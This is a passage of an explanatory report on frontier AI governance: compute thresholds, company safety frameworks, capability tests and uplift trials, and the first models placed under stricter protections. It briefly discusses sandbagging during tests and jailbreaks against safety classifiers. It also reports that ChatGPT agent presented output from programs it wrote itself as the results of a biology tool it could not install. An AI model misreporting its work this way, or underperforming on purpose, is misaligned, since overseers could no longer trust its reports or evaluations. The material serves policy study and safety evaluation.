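If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a model that took 1e25 FLOP to train would take 1e25 / 27, or about 3.7e23, three years later. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the cost would fall from $7 million to about $260,000. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would lower the cost to roughly $100,000. A small firm could then afford to train a model as capable as those the threshold first covered, and the training compute would be far below the threshold.

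Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed to match an older model's performance falls each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a 2-fold to 6-fold yearly reduction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a rough check based on individual models that matched older ones with less compute. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but the researchers had few examples and considered the method quite unreliable.

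| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed three years later for what first took 1e25 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3e24 |
| 3-fold | 3.7e23 |
| 6-fold | 4.6e22 |
| 10-fold | 1e22 |

The rate may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, about 2.7-fold a year, with its own finding that the gain for very small models might be only 20-fold. Much of the gain at larger scales came from a single change, replacing an older network design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. If progress comes in such steps, a threshold could remain useful for several years and then quickly become outdated.

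The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so more and more models cross any fixed threshold. If recent trends continued, about 165 models would exceed 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and about 81 would exceed 1e26 FLOP. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run so far would cover only about 14 to 16.

Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on what it wants to find. It should raise the threshold as the frontier advances if it is looking for abilities that nobody has seen before, and lower it as algorithms improve if it is looking for a known dangerous ability. A single threshold can't serve both purposes. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that training thresholds work only if models trained below them stay harmless, which becomes less likely each time the threshold rises.

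An early draft of SB 1047 tried to allow for better algorithms. It covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 1e26 operations. This was in effect a threshold in effective compute. It would have gone out of date more slowly, but a developer would have had to predict its model's performance to know whether the law applied. The final bill used the compute figure itself and left later updates to a state agency. In an April 2025 comment on the draft California report, LawAI, a legal research organisation, called updating perhaps the most important part of an AI policy. Under SB 53, a state department reviews the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027.

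### Capability that training compute misses

The argument for reviewing the largest models depends on those models also being the most capable, which was often untrue in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as programming.

OpenAI achieved this by putting more effort into post-training. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. From about September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly 10-fold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.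 Epoch AI calls the 10-fold figure rough, and it varies between benchmarks.

Epoch AI also estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. According to the law-journal article, GPT-4 used about a fifth of 1e26, so most of the best models of that period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have used less than about 6e25. These are outsiders' estimates, since companies rarely publish the figures, but they suggest that a 1e26 threshold would have missed many of the models it was meant for, and that the European threshold would probably have covered them.

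Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Developers had expanded reinforcement learning quickly because it started from a small base. Epoch AI cites one estimate that reinforcement learning compute was growing 10-fold every four months. At that pace, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-5. Compute could again become a better guide to capability if the law counts reinforcement learning, but a law that counts only pretraining will leave out a growing share of what makes a model capable.

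A model can also perform better if it does more computation during use, for example by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the European threshold nor the former US federal one counts this computation. He suggests that an ability needing 1e26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 1e24 in a model that compensates with more computation during use. Repeating the extra computation for every query is expensive when serving millions of customers, but the expense is less of an obstacle for an attacker with one valuable target.

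Distillation causes a similar problem because a small model that learns from a larger one may need less than 1e25 operations of its own. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that distilling a model may not avoid the AI Act, because the Commission can also classify models by benchmarks. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that American and European rules adjust for techniques that save training compute, so that developers can't use them to stay below a legal threshold.

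Some dangerous models were never large. Researchers once changed MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. The executive order's lower threshold for biology was meant to cover specialised models. It was set at 1e23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, but even that may be too high for some of them.

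### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known academic case against these rules. She pointed out that neither the White House nor the EU had explained its choice of threshold (1e26 and 1e25, respectively). She also argued that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, which would make any threshold a guess. A threshold that is too low would give regulators more reports than they can handle, and one that is too high would cover no models.

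Hooker supported this by citing small models that beat large ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperforms the older, 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Such examples compare parameters, not computation, and the models are often from different years. They are good evidence that fixed thresholds become outdated, but weaker evidence against the claim that, among models trained at about the same time, the largest run is the most likely to produce something new. Epoch AI's findings on 2025 models are a more serious problem for that claim.

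The difficulty of prediction also supports both sides. If nobody can predict what ten times as much compute will bring, nobody can justify 1e26 as the point where danger begins. But that uncertainty is also a good reason to examine the models produced by the largest runs closely.

Hooker recommended a threshold that moves automatically with the models released each year, combined with an index of several performance measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) also argues for moving thresholds, though Cohere trains language models and has an interest in the result. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. The index is less useful for development requirements, because a company can't measure the performance of a model it hasn't yet trained.

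*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises a different objection, that a threshold gives developers another reason to find ways to use less compute, which weakens the threshold further. This is true, but the effect is probably small because developers already have a strong reason to cut bills of tens of millions of dollars. It could matter more for a company planning a run at 1.1e25, which might stop at 9.9e24 instead.

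Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure, but they reply that it should only be used to select models for closer review. Heim and Koessler want cheap, provisional duties at this stage, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model, and taking some precautions that the developer may drop if they prove unnecessary. Capability tests would then determine which costly safeguards the model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against using compute directly for high-stakes decisions, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage system. Other regulators use simple thresholds in a similar way. American environmental officials check whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration before they order a full risk assessment, and the EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least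 45 million monthly users.

This addresses the complaint about large, harmless models, since a model that passes the capability tests can return to lighter rules. It does much less about small, dangerous models, because a model below the compute threshold may never undergo those tests. The European Commission can designate such a model, but it first has to learn that the model exists and what it can do. Cheap benchmarks like those METR proposes would help if every developer of general-purpose models had to run them, regardless of training compute.

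## 2024 to early 2025: defining dangerous capabilities before any model has them

A capability test can trigger stricter controls only if the developer has first decided which capability to look for. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to make and publish that decision by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China.

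Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. It would explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give examples. It would develop a model further only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below the thresholds, and in the extreme case it would not develop the model at all.

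The commitments were voluntary, and each company could choose whether to base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. Companies agreed to assess risks before release, but before and during training only "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists details that could make this phrase more specific, such as who owns the computing cluster, how the developer protects it, and how many weeks the testers will have. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

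Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published full policies, according to the latest available count, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). IBM and Samsung had published related documents. The other six, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing, according to an undated list on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies, and its March 2025 edition allows a comparison.

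| Element | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out full capability in tests | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
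| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

METR recorded whether each policy covers a subject, which is a poor measure of how strict the policy is. Even so, all twelve companies explained how they would change their policies, but four (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) gave no conditions for halting development.

### How to build a capability threshold

Companies usually begin with threat modelling, or working out how someone might use a model to cause a disaster. They can start from the disaster and work backwards, or start from what models can do and ask what harm might follow. The Frontier Model Forum describes a mixture of both, with help from outside experts, forecasting studies and simulated attacks. Google DeepMind then looks for the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm, and calls this a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

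For biological weapons, the harm might be an attack that kills thousands of people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, divides the path to such an attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Analysts then look for the stages where people without expert training now fail. Much of the science is public, so access to information is probably not the main obstacle. Laboratory work is harder, because beginners often can't tell why an experiment failed. An experienced biologist at their side could help, so the threshold describes a model that can take the biologist's place.

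Some invented numbers show why the obstacle matters so much. Suppose a beginner has a 90% chance of completing the first stage, then 50%, 5%, 30% and 50% for the others. The chance of completing all five is:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0034, or about 1 in 300

A model that raises the chance of passing the third stage from 5% to 50% makes overall success ten times as likely, about 1 in 30, while one that makes the first stage certain barely changes the result. If the analysts misidentify which stage is the main obstacle, the company will test for the wrong ability. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) therefore required staff to make a convincing case that they had not left out any threat that carried substantial risk.

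OpenAI used five criteria to decide which dangers deserved thresholds. The route to harm had to be plausible, and the relevant ability had to be measurable. The harm had to be severe, impossible to cause with existing tools, and either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these criteria, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research.

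### Four wordings of one threshold

By April 2025, at least eight companies had defined a threshold for AI help with biological weapons. The table compares four of these thresholds. Google DeepMind's wording comes from its first framework (May 2024), and Meta's comes from its February 2025 framework.

| Company | Whom the model would help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
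| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with basic relevant technical training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Non-experts | Develop a known biological threat | Other means |
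| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Complete the complex laboratory work behind a known weapon of medium impact | Existing tools, including other frontier models |

All four describe roughly the same person, someone with some education but no expertise in weapons. They differ more in the baseline against which they measure the model's help. OpenAI chose a year when the public did not yet have capable chatbots, so help that any chatbot now gives still counts. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which allows comparison with rivals' models. Anthropic had ruled out that comparison in 2023.

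The Frontier Model Forum calls the danger of a moving baseline "risk creep". Suppose a company tolerates an increase of up to two percentage points in a beginner's chance of success, and each new model on the market raises that chance by one point. Every model passes if the company compares it with its predecessor, but the third fails if the baseline stays fixed. A fixed baseline, like any strict standard in the Forum's view, may cause a careful developer to fall behind its rivals.

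In the main text of Anthropic's policy, the threshold covers help to make or obtain a weapon "and" deploy it, but the appendix has "or" instead of "and". A model that can help someone produce a weapon but not deploy it therefore crosses the threshold in the appendix, but arguably not the one in the main text.

None of the four put a number on how much help is too much. OpenAI used the word "meaningful", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind used "significantly". Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of more precise abilities, which it planned to share with government institutes and the Forum. Keeping the list secret is defensible because it might help an attacker, but it means the public can't check whether a model has reached the threshold. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a comparison by the Future of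 Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI had not explained how it set its thresholds and that Google DeepMind had given no details of its analysis.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also described models that could help experts create a new threat. OpenAI rates such a model Critical. It gives the same rating to a model that can be connected to equipment and carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention.

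### What the policies required during development

OpenAI reduced its four levels to two. High meant that a model significantly increased an existing danger, and Critical meant that it created a new kind of danger. A High model needed strong security during development, but it needed safeguards against misuse only before external release. For a model rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI also required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use by its staff. A Critical model needed safeguards during development, even if OpenAI did not plan to release it.

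OpenAI had dropped the beta version's plan to test at every doubling of effective compute. Instead, if its forecasts suggested that a model might pose a severe risk before release, it would choose a point during development to test the model. This saves effort on harmless models, but if a forecast underestimates the risk, OpenAI may skip the test that would reveal the error. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* also criticizes the removal of the Low and Medium levels, which had given outsiders a scale for comparing models that were not yet dangerous.

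Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless its staff could show that the model was far enough below it. The company would then strengthen security and, until it had done so, pause the pretraining of any other model that became equally capable. In the meantime, it could use temporary measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it would delete the weights. Training could continue once security was strong enough, even if the safeguards against misuse weren't ready.

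In its first framework, Google DeepMind planned to test after every 6-fold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model set off an early warning before the protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take further steps such as more precise tests. In the second version, from February 2025, it added that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other companies did the same. Meta's commitment, the shortest of the four, was to stop development if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk.

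### Abilities that appear suddenly

A threshold is of little use for training decisions if a model can jump over it between two tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases of such jumps, including GPT-3's in arithmetic. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

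*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the sudden jumps in ability mostly come from how the tasks are scored. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.

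If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 70% per step it succeeds 3% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. An evaluator who records only completed tasks would therefore see almost no progress and then a sharp jump, even though the model's skill at each step improved gradually.

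This is the best reply to the fear of sudden abilities because it suggests what to measure. Testers who score each step can anticipate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed something similar when it predicted GPT-4's results on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But the report also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

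The reply works less well for dangerous abilities than for arithmetic. Testers need to know the steps in advance, and a successful attacker might find a route that skips the hardest step. Anthropic asked its testers to forecast how further training would change the results, but called these forecasts informal. It had also dropped its numerical safety buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size.

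### Abilities that only a skilled tester finds

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the tester's work of drawing out the most the model can do, for example by wording requests carefully, giving it tools, letting it try many times or training it briefly on the task. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed such techniques in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. Most techniques raised test scores by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would have. Techniques that involved further training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training run.

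A developer might test a model in January, find it safely below a threshold, and discover in July that someone with a better technique can push it over. Anthropic informally estimated that such techniques add the equivalent of a 3-fold increase in compute each year, or about 1.7-fold in six months. One unusually good technique could add more than a year of average gains.

OpenAI treated any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its testers used the best tools available and a version of the model that almost never refused dangerous requests. Anthropic also removed the safety training before testing, and asked its staff to match the effort of a realistic attacker. In 2023 it had set this effort at 1% of the training compute, but it found that such specific rules went out of date. The realistic-attacker standard is more sensible but harder to check, because people can disagree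 about how hard such an attacker would try.

The model may also hold back during testing, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI planned to find a testing method that overcomes this or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

Anthropic's burden of proof is the strongest answer to all these problems, because a developer that can't rule out an ability has to act as if the model had it. The drawback is false alarms. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period when its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold, but its staff could not rule out the danger and would have to add the protection anyway.

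### Harms that have never happened

Nobody can count mass-casualty attacks carried out with an AI model's help, because there have been none. The absence of attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. If attacks occur at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the quiet years leave plausible:

r ≈ 3 / T

Two years without an attack rule out only rates above about 1.5 attacks a year. Ruling out a rate above one attack a century would take 300 years without an attack. This calculation also assumes that the models stay the same, but each year's models are more capable than the earlier ones.

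Critics can fairly say that thresholds without data are guesses. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns developers against becoming too speculative.

Even if a harm has never occurred, some of the steps needed to cause it may have been tried. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax bacteria over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 and killed nobody, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Cases like this suggest where attackers fail, and researchers can measure how well ordinary people perform similar but harmless laboratory tasks. This evidence is thin, but it is enough to choose which obstacle to watch, though not to estimate how many attacks a model would cause by removing it.

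### Tests that stand in for the harm

It would be unethical to ask students to make a pathogen to see whether a chatbot helps, so developers use substitute tests. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are worrying, it can order a "deep dive", which might include attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with exam questions, tasks in acquiring materials, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

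The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds it challenging to set biological thresholds and to test models against them, partly because the abilities that would help an attacker also help ordinary biologists. An exam tests knowledge, but a beginner in a laboratory also needs steady hands and patience. Even a model that knows more than any professor might not notice from a typed description that the user has contaminated the sample.

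Uplift trials test more directly whether a model helps people do dangerous things, but they are slow and expensive, and small ones give very uncertain results. Suppose 20 people attempt a harmless laboratory task without a model and 2 succeed, while 5 of another 20 succeed with one. The model seems to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, but with groups this small, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 38. The company could correctly report that it found no statistically significant effect, and a critic could correctly reply that the model might have more than quadrupled the success rate.

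Easy tests are more useful for ruling a danger out. If a model can't answer basic questions about laboratory work, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through a whole project. Anthropic applied this logic to the automation of AI research. It would assume that a model could not replace a researcher until the model could do a wide range of programming tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. The method is easy to use and reasonably safe, but it stops working once models pass the tests, because testers then have no easy way to find out whether a model is dangerous.

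A company can also measure the acceleration it fears in AI research directly, by tracking its own progress. Anthropic set a threshold at two years of average progress in a single year. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so the threshold is growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. OpenAI's Critical level includes a similar measure, which is met when a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Research will already have been moving at five times the earlier speed for months when the threshold is met, so OpenAI paired it with an earlier sign, the arrival of a research agent better than any human scientist.

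### Tiers that nobody had defined

The rules were least specific for the most dangerous models. In October 2024 Anthropic had not yet defined any thresholds for ASL-4, even though its staff were required to check that a model needing ASL-3 protection did not need ASL-4 protection before deploying it. By March 2025, according to METR, the company had written a threshold for weapons, which covered models that would substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It had no threshold for cyberattacks and promised to keep studying them.

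OpenAI defined the Critical abilities but not the protections they would require, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. OpenAI said it would halt further development if a model gained Critical abilities before the company had specified those protections.

Companies have good reasons to leave the top tier unfinished. A rule written years early might require the wrong protections, and a company learns a lot from the models just below the threshold. Halting training by default also gives the company a reason to finish the standard in time. The weakness is that the same company decides whether a model is Critical and then writes the standard that would let training resume. If it has not written the standard beforehand, it will have to do so while an expensive training run is paused.

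### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Companies define most tiers by capability because risk is hard to measure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered limiting risk directly. For instance, a company or regulator might decide that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

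To set a risk threshold, someone must state how much danger is acceptable. The threshold also accounts for factors that a capability test leaves out, such as safeguards, the number of potential attackers and society's defences. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung judged risk estimates too unreliable for deciding what happens to a particular model.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that N groups attempt an attack each year, and a model raises each group's chance of success by u. The model then adds N × u attacks a year. If society tolerates one extra attack in 1,000 years, the limit is:

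u ≤ 0.001 / N

The highest allowable u is 0.05 percentage points if N is two groups a year, and 0.0005 percentage points if N is 200. Nobody knows N to within a factor of ten. An uplift trial with 20 people in each arm could not detect an effect of either size.

They therefore recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They also thought regulators should ultimately set the limits on risk, since the public bears it. This division of labour seems right, but companies had mostly set capability thresholds without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not publish what probability of such harm it would consider unacceptable. METR notes that there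 is no consensus on an acceptable level. A company that forbids "significant" help has still made some guess about N that outsiders can't see.

Google DeepMind later moved towards combining capability and risk thresholds. In the third version of its framework, the threshold for weapons covers help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this is partly a risk threshold, and the risk is just as hard to estimate.

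### How fast a test can expire

All these thresholds depend on a company having time to act between the first warning and the danger. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, shows how little time there may be, although it has nothing to do with weapons. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared that the test could no longer distinguish the best models.

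The two scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early models may have lost marks for correct answers, so the true starting point could have been somewhat higher than 5%, but a few more marks would hardly change the comparison.

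If the best score had followed a standard S-shaped curve between those two points, it would have risen from 20% to 80% in about six months. In 2024, Anthropic had extended the maximum time between its full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It also allowed about a month for each assessment. If a dangerous ability grew this fast, a model could score 20% at one assessment and its successor 80% at the next.

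One remedy is to start earlier. OpenAI planned to begin work on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. But better security for model weights can take much longer than six months to build, so a company may have to start while its models still fail almost every question on the test.

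## May 2025 to February 2026: the first models placed in higher tiers

Anthropic began building ASL-3 protection before it knew that any of its models needed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the weapons threshold to stay in ASL-2, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next top model the stronger protection, even if staff had not yet determined whether the model required it. Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the launch the first real test of the company's policy.

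### The tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used two kinds of test. A model that does badly on a "rule-out" test almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability. A "rule-in" test is hard enough that a good result shows the model has it. Most were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require trials with people.

In its main trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model released at the same time) scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only group's score.

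Anthropic considered a gain of up to 2.8-fold acceptable and a gain of 5-fold or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's gain was below 2.8-fold, but so close that Anthropic would not rule out ASL-3. That was sensible, because the trial was too small to measure the gain precisely. The averages for Opus 4 and the internet group each had a margin of 13 points. If both were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true gain could be as low as 1.3-fold or as high as 6.3-fold. The measured gain also could not have reached 5-fold, since even perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's average.

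| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, gain over the internet alone | Acceptable up to 2.8-fold; significant extra risk from 5-fold | 2.53-fold | 1.70-fold |
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, success within five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
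| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing virus DNA that would assemble and get past suppliers' screening | A full design for at least one pathogen | None | None |

These results are mixed. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one virology task, but it did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 18. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Everyone in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake.

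Sonnet 4 shows how much judgement went into the decision. Both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 because the model's gain in the planning trial was smaller and Deloitte found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, which was meant for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. A single outside expert spent two days assessing this and found Opus 4 about as capable as its predecessor. The model was clearly below the bar on four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic called its description of the ASL-4 danger preliminary, so it was less certain about where the threshold should be than about whether the model was below it.

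At launch, Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and said it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. It did not know how much practical laboratory skill matters compared with theory, or how improvements in a written plan would affect a real attack. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which tested for nuclear and radiological risks, shared only general results.

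### What ASL-3 switched on

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for security, which is the half of ASL-3 that matters most during development. An employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Software on company devices blocks programs that Anthropic has not approved. Changes to sensitive code need extra review, and Claude helps review the routine ones. Security and related staff made up 5.2% of employees, at the low end of the 5–10% that Anthropic had anticipated in its policy.

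Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, the measure RAND's experts had disagreed about. It called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them so low that a thief who had already broken in would struggle to copy a model unnoticed.

ASL-3 does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, because Anthropic reasoned that the model would not add much to what they can already do. ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The argument about states doesn't apply to them, because an employee with access could sell a copy of the model to someone much less capable than a state. RAND's SL3, by comparison, is meant to stop insiders.

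For deployment, Anthropic added classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably defeat the safeguards across many questions. Anthropic focused on these because its advisers thought an attacker would need repeated help over a long period. It therefore made no special effort to block single facts such as the formula for sarin. Slower monitors review conversations afterwards, outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and vetted customers can apply for exemptions. Testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it could fix.

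### ChatGPT agent and biology

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the product's tests and safeguards, treats the agent as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several minor improvements could together take a model over the threshold. This approach guards against "risk creep", the moving baseline that concerns the Frontier Model Forum.

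The test results were mixed here too. The agent beat earlier OpenAI models at finding errors in laboratory protocols but scored below the median scientist. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. When the agent could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. Seven outside experts rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but they also found mistakes that could make a semi-experienced attacker lose months of work.

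That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven companies to have run an uplift trial. OpenAI now reported a test close to an uplift trial. People without a biology background took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents, one with ordinary resources such as search engines and one with the AI agent as well. On questions about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the AI agent and 50.5% with it. On questions about anthrax, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with.

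OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect, but the study could not reliably detect smaller ones. The groups had 33 to 48 people, several times as many as Anthropic's, and participants had at least a day beforehand to familiarize themselves with the agent. But a one-hour quiz is a poor proxy for a real attempt to cause harm, which OpenAI expected to take weeks or months. OpenAI also ran the quizzes to test its safeguards, using a pre-release version of the product. The low gain is therefore evidence about residual risk and does not show that the model lacked the ability.

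The safeguards resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons, placed two layers of automated monitoring around it, and banned users who kept asking. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks during testing, and OpenAI patched them. To protect the weights, the company listed access controls, monitoring, hardened systems and limits on outgoing data, but gave few details. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision to act without definitive proof. The decision also made OpenAI more dependent on its safeguards, because it could no longer argue that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

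### GPT-5.3-Codex and cybersecurity

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High for cybersecurity but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. A model at this level removes an obstacle to large-scale cyberattacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of serious software flaws.

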